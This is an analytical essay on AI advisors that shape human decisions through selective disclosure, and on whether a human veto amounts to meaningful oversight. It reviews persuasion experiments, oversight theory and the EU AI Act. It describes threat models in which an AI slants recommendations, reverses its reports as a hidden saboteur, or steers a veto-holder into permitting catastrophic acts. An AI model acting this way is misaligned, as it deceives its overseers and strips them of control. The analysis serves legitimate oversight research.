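The advisor's task is harder when the decision-maker is less predictable. In *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024), she may take any action that is nearly the best for her. An advisor who sends only recommendations may then get half of what a more detailed policy would give him, even with two actions and three states. *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (2021) proves that if her payoffs depend on a type that varies at random, no fast method can guarantee him any fixed fraction of the most he could get, even when she has only two actions, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

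The decision-maker also has the easier computational problem when evidence cannot be forged. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) considers cases such as a job candidate who can show only the certificates she really has. If the advisor commits to a rule for showing evidence and there are many states, no fast method can guarantee him more than a tiny fraction of his best payoff (under the same conjecture). If the decision-maker instead commits to a list of evidence she will accept, she can choose the better of "accept everything" and "reject everything". This makes her right at least half the time, and so at least half as often as her best rule would. The advisor's problem becomes easy, however, if he can send some message in every state, such as silence.

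All these results concern guarantees that hold for every problem of a given kind. An advisor who tries many messages and keeps the ones that work doesn't need such a guarantee. Developers can train a language model in much the same way.

### Language models persuading language models

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had one language model argue for a claim and another state its position on a seven-point scale, from strongly oppose to strongly support. They took 475 claims from four collections of debates and arguments. The listener was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. They then trained an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 cases, with a reward that rose as the listener moved towards the claim. The persuaders all date from 2024 or early 2025:

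| Persuader | Average gain after one message | Average gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after training | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Training nearly doubled the small model's gain over three rounds, but it still gained far less than the strongest persuaders. It also improved against listeners it had not trained against. Its gain from a single message to Mistral 7B, for instance, rose from 1.21 points to 1.45. The listener mattered more than the training, since the untrained model moved Mistral by more than a point but did not move Llama 3.1 8B.

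Cheng and You present these gains as strategic persuasion in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense, but the largest are hard to reconcile with a rational listener. Suppose she chooses the position nearest to her best estimate. Her later estimates must average to her prior, so the persuader can gain only from rounding. Rounding can have lowered her first position and can raise her later ones by at most half a point each, so no policy she understands could raise her average position by more than one point. DeepSeek-R1 raised it by 1.27. If Llama 3.1 8B chooses its positions in this way, it must have taken some of the arguments at face value. It had no description of the persuader's policy to help it discount them.

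The evidence that larger models disclose information strategically is also indirect. Cheng and You found that larger models' messages varied more from round to round and treated this as a sign that the models were adapting what they revealed, but a persuader with nothing to reveal can also vary its arguments. The only human participants were 45 people who read 149 transcripts and judged whether the listener's changes of position were reasonable.

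### A promise made inside the message

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the approval example. The persuader knows whether the state is good or bad, and the listener, who doesn't, has to accept or reject a proposal. The persuader states in its message how often someone in its position would lie, rather than making a commitment beforehand.

In their example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance he is lying about it. If she believes him, his praise has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25, which is enough to raise her confidence that the car is good from 45% to just over 50%. But nothing holds him to the 80%. He picks both the number and the description after seeing the car, so both are cheap talk, and a buyer who knows he always wants a sale should ignore them.

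The language models did not ignore it. He and colleagues tested two versions of the method, one with explicit calculations and one in everyday language, against two kinds of ordinary persuasion. With DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, as the persuader, and listeners that had instructions about Bayesian persuasion, the acceptance rates over 1,000 scenarios were:

| Method | Models told the priors and payoffs | Models had to infer them |
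|---|---|---|
| Stated honesty rate, with calculations | 98% | 89% |
| Stated honesty rate, in everyday language | 85% | 98% |
| Simple persuasion | 21% | 62% |
| Persuasion with rhetorical techniques | 38% | 74% |

These figures count acceptances, whether or not accepting was the right decision. If a persuader states a plausible honesty rate and then describes every case as good, the listener is in the same position as the official who trusts a policy her advisor has abandoned.

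He and colleagues altered the calculations to test whether listeners were persuaded by the reasoning or by its appearance. They used the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 as both persuader and listener, with 100 scenarios for each version. Listeners given instructions about Bayesian persuasion accepted 80% of proposals when the calculations were correct, 75% when they looked the same but were irrelevant to the decision, and 56% when they were wrong. The listeners therefore noticed many errors, but correct calculations persuaded them only slightly more often than irrelevant ones. He and colleagues attribute most of the effect to an air of authority.

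They also asked 25 AI researchers to compare messages in pairs without knowing which method had produced them. In 63% of comparisons, the researchers preferred the message with a stated honesty rate, but they did not make any decisions based on the advice.

### What makes a model persuasive to people

Much larger experiments have tested how well AI arguments persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a given position. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

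The study assigned the models at random to one of eight persuasion strategies, which separates the effect of information from that of style. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Those told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, the most of any strategy. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point on average, although in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory a persuader benefits from giving people separate private explanations.

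A crude search for better messages was also effective, even though it did not compute an optimal policy. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change the listener's mind most. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies, and the one predicted to be most persuasive was sent. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

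Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. An AI fact-checker with access to web search, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals on a sample, judged 81% of all the claims accurate. The share was lower when the most persuasive models had instructions to supply information:

| Model | Accurate claims under other instructions | Accurate claims when told to supply information |
|---|---|---|
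| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that a model makes more mistakes when it is pushed to produce more claims.

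### Against debaters and canvassers

In a later series of experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set newer models against skilled people. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. On ten British policy issues, the results were:

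| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The AI models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

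The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood by their partner.

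This experiment varied length and speed, so it cannot by itself isolate the effect of the number of claims. Other comparisons also suggest that the number of claims matters. It predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for it, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer statistically significant. They couldn't tell whether each claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

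A reader who understood how her partner chose its claims would give their number little weight. The models were told which side to take, and could presumably have found dozens of claims for the other side. If so, 37 favourable claims are nearly as likely when the position is wrong as when it is right, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Giving the number much weight would repeat the mistake of the naive official who saw three favourable test results picked from ten.

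People also failed to screen out errors. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

The last experiment measured how much of a real £1 bonus participants chose to give to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject.

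Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. However, a single conversation is a poor model of an assistant that someone consults every day, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

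### Argument and selective disclosure

The experiments differ in how much of the theory they test:

| Experiment | Who decides | Does the persuader know something the listener can't see? | Does the listener know its policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and You | Language models | In the formal model, but the topics are matters of opinion | No |
| He and colleagues | Language models | Yes | Only what the persuader claims |
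| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | People | No private facts | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | People | No private facts | No |

Only the work by He and colleagues clearly tests an informed advisor who decides what to reveal, and its decision-makers are language models. The experiments with people instead test whether a model can persuade them by argument. They show that it can change opinions and small donations, but most of the issues have no agreed right answer, so the results don't measure how often people would have decided better without the AI.

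An experiment with a hidden sponsor would be closer to the theory, because only the assistant would have information about which product is sponsored. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, tests AI persuasion in a simulated online shopping task. Shoppers can scroll past an ordinary advertisement or block it, but they can't easily separate a sponsored recommendation from the rest of an assistant's answer. In Rayo and Segal's model, a platform similarly profits when users can't tell its two kinds of advertisement apart.

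Evidence on how often people override an AI's advice is even more limited. None of the experiments in the table gave people a recommendation that was clearly right or wrong and counted how many followed it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, report that people defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly. Liu and Sinchaisri's small forecasting experiment measured how much weight people gave an AI's figure, not how often they followed right or wrong advice. Neither study shows how often people would catch an advisor that slants its recommendations just enough to win their agreement.

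The urn game that Fréchette and colleagues ran with students could supply that rate if a language model played the sender, who wants the receiver to guess red. The urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. If the model's plan is binding and the receiver can see it, the best plan is to say "red" after every red ball and half of the blue ones, which leads the receiver to guess red two times in three. If the receiver trusts the plan without seeing it, the model can say "red" every time and get a guess of red every time. Running both versions with human receivers would measure how close the model comes to the best plan, and how much more it gains when people trust a plan they can't see.

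## Whether keeping the final decision is meaningful human control

Many plans for governing AI let a system advise and leave every final decision to a person. The official in the approval example works this way. Nobody can overrule her, but 60 of her 100 decisions would change if her advisor wanted the opposite. Whether this counts as human control depends on what control means.

### Tracking and tracing

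The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about weapons that select their own targets. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons soon adopted the phrase, although nobody had defined it precisely.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition of meaningful human control with two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. They based it on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

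*Tracking* means that a decision-making system, including the people in it, responds to the facts and human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. It must also respond correctly in situations that could have arisen but didn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

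*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it may do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. If the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, no one person meets both parts of the condition. The condition also fails if a developer knows that his AI recommends every project, while the official who signs the approvals believes it is selective.

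Neither condition requires a person to make the final decision. A system could satisfy both with no operator present if it reliably followed the reasons of the people who deployed it and at least one of them understood it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this. Other writers on weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

The definition also doesn't specify whose reasons count as relevant. If a developer builds an AI to win approvals and understands what it does, the AI tracks his reasons, and its actions trace back to him. The AI may then be under meaningful human control by the developer rather than the official.

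### Presence, vetoes and accountability

A person can be "in the loop" without controlling anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the example of an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) explains that merely requiring an operator is too loose a standard, because the operator may know only what the system supplies, have little time to decide, and be influenced by how the system presents the information.

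In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that people confuse two meanings of "loop". Someone whose friends keep her in the loop receives information, while an operator in a robot's control loop sends instructions back to the machine. Adding a person also doesn't guarantee better decisions. The paper cites Vaccaro and colleagues, who reviewed more than 100 studies and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses concentrated in decision tasks.

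A veto gives a person more control than merely being present, because it has an effect when she uses it. But it only lets her block proposals, and it gives her no information about which ones to block or what options nobody has proposed.

In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses Herbert, an executive who has the final say on hiring. He rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited AI system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it isn't, and he can't see how it reached its recommendation. Kozlovski argues that Herbert isn't to blame for the discrimination, can't explain it, and doesn't reveal any prejudice of his own by following the advice. A company could still name him as the person accountable for the decision, but that wouldn't give him any control over the bias.

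The official who knows her advisor's policy is in a different position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept responsibility for the result. The official is likewise responsible when she approves a project she knows has an even chance of being bad, even though her advisor set the odds.

### The argument against relying on the right to decide

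The argument that the right to decide isn't enough has three premises:

1. A person controls a decision to the extent that it responds to her reasons and not to someone else's aims.
2. An advisor who chooses what she learns can, within limits, make her decision respond to his aims.
3. If she ignores his advice, she has only her prior to go on.

If all three are true, she can hold the right to decide while someone else has much of the control, and ignoring him doesn't give her the information she needs to take it back.

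In the approval example, her decisions respond to her own reasons as well as to her advisor's aims. If she required 75% confidence instead of 50%, the advisor would get 40 approvals instead of 60. Her right to decide also keeps him from getting all 100. The argument therefore shows only that the right is insufficient, not that it is worthless.

The tracking condition suggests a way to measure how closely her decisions follow the facts she cares about. The table compares how often she approves good projects with how often she approves bad ones. The score is illustrative and doesn't come from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

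| Her source of information | Approves if good | Approves if bad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| An advisor who wants rejection and stays silent | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| An advisor who wants approval and uses his best policy | 100% | 43% | 57 points |
| Full disclosure | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

If the official ignores the advisor who wants approval, the score falls from 57 points to 0. She decides 70 projects correctly either way, but her decisions follow the facts more closely when she listens to him. If she rejects everything because she knows nothing, she is free of his influence but still isn't in control in the tracking sense.

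### Testing the premises

A fully aligned advisor tells the official everything, and her decisions follow the facts perfectly. His aims also shape her decisions, which does no harm while they match hers, but they might not match if hers changed. Suppose she begins to care about noise, and 10 of the 30 good projects are too noisy for her. An advisor who follows her reasons will start to report noise. If his aims only happened to coincide with hers, he won't, and she will approve all 30. His past accuracy doesn't show what he was responding to, as with the classifier that detected snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that a system's responsiveness to human reasons be demonstrable and verifiable.

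If the official rejects everything without advice, an advisor who wants rejections can get them by saying nothing. Her right to ignore advice is then useless because he gives none. She would make the same decisions with no advisor, but he still has influence because he could change her decisions if he wanted different ones. That influence depends on her having no other source, so a silent advisor among several who speak might have none.

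If the official can commit beforehand to a stricter standard for accepting recommendations, her right to decide gets her information that she couldn't get by refusing them one at a time, so ignoring advice doesn't always leave her with only her prior.

A veto has its greatest value when a mistake would be catastrophic. Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 acts, each worth 1 if it is safe. One in 100 is catastrophic and costs 1,000. The person with the veto knows these odds and can't tell the acts apart, so without advice she refuses them all. The AI wants her to allow as many as possible:

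| Arrangement | Catastrophic acts carried out | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acts without permission | 100 | −90,100 |
| She refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| She has a veto and knows the AI's policy | about 10 | 0 |
| She has a veto and the AI tells her everything | 0 | 9,900 |
| She has a veto but wrongly trusts the AI | 100 | −90,100 |

Under its best policy, the AI recommends all 9,900 safe acts and adds catastrophic ones until she is indifferent between allowing and refusing what it recommends. The veto prevents about 90 catastrophes and saves her 90,100. If each catastrophe cost a million instead of 1,000, the AI could get her to allow only about one catastrophe in every million proposals. She demands more evidence when the stakes are higher, so the veto blocks a larger share of catastrophes.

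This protection works only if she knows the policy and the odds, refusing is safe, and the AI needs her permission to act. If a dam is about to fail and the AI monitoring it doesn't warn her, her veto doesn't help because there is no proposal to refuse.

Finally, even a fully informed official can lose much of her control if her advisor drafts the options. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Suppose the official's ideal budget is 40, the current budget is 10, and the advisor wants the largest budget possible. If she can only accept his proposal or keep the current budget, he can ask for 70. Because 70 and 10 are equally far from 40, she is indifferent and, by the usual assumption, accepts. If refusal meant a budget of 0, he could ask for 80. If she could amend the proposal, she would set the budget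 at 40.

### When her reasons don't settle the choice

An advisor can sometimes determine a decision without making it less responsive to the decision-maker's reasons. Kozlovski argues that reasons often fail to pick out a best option, and that accounts of tracking have overlooked this. He uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and it may not.

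Suppose an official faces 100 choices that her own reasons don't settle, and she follows her advisor's recommendation each time. He can determine all 100 decisions without hiding anything. She will never make a choice that her reasons rule out, so checking only whether her decisions track her reasons would not reveal a problem.

Kozlovski reports the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that when reasons don't settle a choice between two options, people can commit themselves to one and so create a new reason to choose it. On that view, these are the choices in which people shape their own lives, so an advisor who makes them for someone takes away something important. Kozlovski leaves possible solutions to future research. As a precaution, the advisor could point out when reasons don't settle the choice and recommend neither option.

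### Truthful selection and manipulation

One objection is that truthful information can't deprive anyone of control, because the advisor neither lies nor threatens and the official is free to act on what she learns.

The philosopher Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that should govern them. By this standard, the advisor in the approval example doesn't manipulate the official, because she correctly believes that a recommended project has a 50% chance of being good. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence. The advisor doesn't manipulate the official by this definition either, because she knows his policy.

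Other accounts of manipulation are broader. Moti Gorin, in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), argues that someone who gives another person good reasons can still be manipulating them, if he doesn't care whether the reasons are good. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) similarly emphasises the influencer's indifference to whether he reveals reasons to the other person. An advisor who would recommend every project if the decision-maker let him is indifferent in this way.

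Another test is whether the advisor dominates the decision-maker. In Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices without having to track her interests. Whether choosing the evidence counts as interference is debatable. Pettit counts some omissions as interference, such as a pharmacist refusing without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine. An advisor who withholds a vital fact that no one else could supply is more like the pharmacist than a journalist is when he declines a story that many others could cover.

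The argument about control doesn't depend on which of these accounts is correct. An advisor can determine a decision without wronging anyone, as an honest doctor does when a patient follows her advice. Manipulation matters to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven because a manipulated person's behaviour responds to someone else's reasons rather than her own. This is only partly true in the approval example, since the decision-maker's threshold still limits what the advisor can achieve.

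### Rulers and their counsellors

A second objection is that rulers have always depended on advisors, so if such dependence ruled out control, no king or president would ever have been in control.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a command rests on the will of the person who gives it and serves his benefit, while counsel gives reasons based on the benefit of the person who receives it, who has no obligation to follow it. He also required a counsellor's interests to be consistent with those of the person he advises, and called people who urge a course for their own benefit corrupt counsellors. The advisor in the approval example gives what looks like counsel but chooses it for his own benefit. Hobbes recommended hearing counsellors separately, partly because members of an assembly influence one another.

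Max Weber, writing early in the twentieth century, compared a political leader facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. He thought that bureaucracies increase the officials' advantage by keeping what they know secret. He proposed giving parliament a right of inquiry, so that committees could question experts under oath and learn facts that officials hadn't chosen to share. In the approval example, the equivalent would be giving the decision-maker a source of information that her advisor doesn't control.

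Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who had supported the Nazi regime, argued in a dialogue published in 1954 that the more power one person holds, the more others compete to control who and what reaches him. Formal power therefore creates an antechamber of people with informal power. An AI assistant that reads an official's mail and summarises her reports is in the same position as those people.

These writers support the objection in part, because they regard dependence on advice as normal. But they also consider it dangerous to depend on one advisor, and they propose remedies that go beyond the right to refuse. Machiavelli warned in *The Prince* that an unwise ruler who relies entirely on one very prudent man may govern well for a while but will soon lose his state to that man.

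The scale of AI advice may also make history a poor guide. Suppose 1,000 officials each decide on 100 projects. If each official has a different advisor and one advisor's aim changes from rejection to approval, 60 of the 100,000 decisions change. If all the officials use the same AI, the same change in its aim alters 60,000 decisions.

### When dependence is the better choice

Someone might accept the argument and still prefer to depend on an advisor, because control is only one of the things people value in a decision. A patient who understands nothing about her illness does better with an honest doctor than alone, and in Aghion and Tirole's model a principal can gain even as her agent's effective authority grows.

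Suppose the official must choose between her own test, which is right 80% of the time, and an AI that claims to report every project truthfully. The AI is either an ally that does so or a saboteur that reverses every report. If she follows the AI, she will always be right if it is an ally and always wrong if it is a saboteur, so she should rely on it as long as the chance that it is a saboteur is below 20%.

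An independent check of a single file would expose this saboteur, because every report is false. A more careful saboteur would reverse only a few reports, or only those on the most important projects, and would be much harder to catch. Relying on an advisor may therefore be reasonable, but that depends on evidence about the advisor that the advisor can't supply.

### An oracle that only answers questions

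In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. He contrasts it with a "genie", which carries out individual commands, and a "sovereign", which pursues broad goals on its own. An oracle leaves every action to people, so at first it seems the safest.

Bostrom doesn't treat this as sufficient. He points out that an oracle could manipulate people through its answers, and suggests precautions such as limiting it to very short replies or comparing the answers of several oracles. Short replies leave less room for rhetoric and dangerous detail, but they don't stop the advisor in the approval example, who needs only the words "approve" and "reject". Comparing oracles helps most if their errors and aims differ, as with competing advisors.

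Bostrom also notes that even an untrustworthy oracle is useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a mathematical proof. The approval example supports this, because the advisor has to make his recommendations more reliable when files are easier for the official to check. As the effort of checking approaches zero, he has to tell her everything.

Another approach removes the oracle's interest in what people do with its answers. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), propose rewarding an oracle only when a random process erases its answer before anyone reads it. The designers then compare the erased answer with what actually happens. The oracle can't gain by influencing a reader, because it receives no reward when someone reads its answer. In the approval example, such an advisor would have no preference between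 approval and rejection. The method requires people to learn the correct answer without the oracle's help, so it suits forecasts of next month's prices better than questions about what would happen if the official approved a dam.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

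- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor how it operates
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 14 particularly emphasizes automation bias when a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reflects the law as of 27 July 2026, shows no changes to these requirements.

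They don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly after it, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

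The power to override is the same as the official's right to decide. The requirement to understand the system's capacities and limits gives her something more, because it could let her learn the error rates and stop following an AI that recommends every project. But if the AI uses the policy that wins the most approvals, she makes no more than 70 right decisions even when she knows the error rates.

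The warning about automation bias is similarly limited. It may help an official who trusts the AI too much, but the Bayesian official has no automation bias and still approves 30 bad projects. She relies on the recommendations exactly as much as is warranted. Making her more cautious would improve her decisions only if the developer expected her caution and supplied better evidence in response.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. It also argues that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. An employer who gives an official two minutes per file can undo the effect of a provider's warning.

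Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Such a rule's value depends on what the two people look at. Two officials who read the same AI-written file reach the same belief and make the same mistakes, unless one of them gets a second source, for example by visiting the site.

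The Act may not cover some influential advisors. Article 6, as adopted in 2024, exempts certain Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions, including some that only perform a preparatory task, unless they profile people. Selecting the facts for a file could look like a preparatory task, even though it determines 60 decisions in the approval example.

Wilson and colleagues find a related loophole in Europe's data-protection law, where some protections apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organisation can try to avoid these protections by adding a person to the process. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The court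 looked at what determined the outcome, even though the lender formally made the decision.

### What recent papers would add to a right to refuse

Recent writers on oversight generally agree that a right to refuse is not enough, but they differ on what else is needed. Liu and Xu require that people understand how the AI reaches its decisions, that there be a clear line of responsibility, and that corrections take effect. If a doctor disputes an AI's diagnosis, for example, the system must let her change it and then use the changed version.

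Kozlovski emphasises access to the system's reasons, but notes Santoni de Sio's later view that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient to close gaps in responsibility. The approval example shows why they may not be sufficient. If the AI has identified a project as bad and recommends it anyway, an honest and complete explanation would reveal this. But if its developer chose a test that doesn't distinguish that project from a good one, the AI can truthfully explain that the project passed, and the official learns nothing new.

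In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that when armed forces buy AI from private companies, a person can be nominally in the loop but lack control if the supplier determines the options or how the model behaves. A supplier can gain this influence without bad intentions, for example by updating a model or restricting its use. Wei and Shu want users to be able to contest outputs, see which model and data produced them, and send difficult cases to higher levels of review. They also argue that no output should directly trigger a consequential action and that the state should be able to replace any supplier's model. The paper is conceptual and presents a public version of their own proprietary design, so it offers no evidence that the design works.

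Wilson and colleagues ask for evidence rather than require a particular design. They would examine who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. They also propose surveys and workplace observation to find out how people who oversee AI actually make decisions.

In *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025) reviewed 58 publications on the AI Act. In their framework, they link oversight to effective explanations and call for accurate and complete information, partly to reduce the risk of manipulation.

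The approval example shows how much each addition could help when an AI's developer wants every project approved:

| Proposal | Main additions | What they could do for the official |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Xu | Understanding, and corrections that take effect | Protect her from a false policy, but leave her at 70 right decisions if the AI uses its best one |
| Kozlovski | Access to the system's reasons | Raise her to 100 if the AI knows the truth, but add nothing if it ran an uninformative test |
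| Wei and Shu | Traceable outputs, further review and replaceable models | Help if the reviewer has other evidence or the new model has other aims |
| Wilson and colleagues | Evidence that human involvement has an effect | Reveal her errors if someone compares her decisions with the facts |
| Calvano and colleagues | Accurate and complete information | Raise her to 100 if the information includes whether each project is good |

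Requiring complete information would help the decision-maker most, but it is the hardest requirement to enforce. An inspector can check whether the statements in a file are true by comparing them with their sources, but to find out what the file omits, including tests the developer chose not to run, he has to investigate the projects himself.
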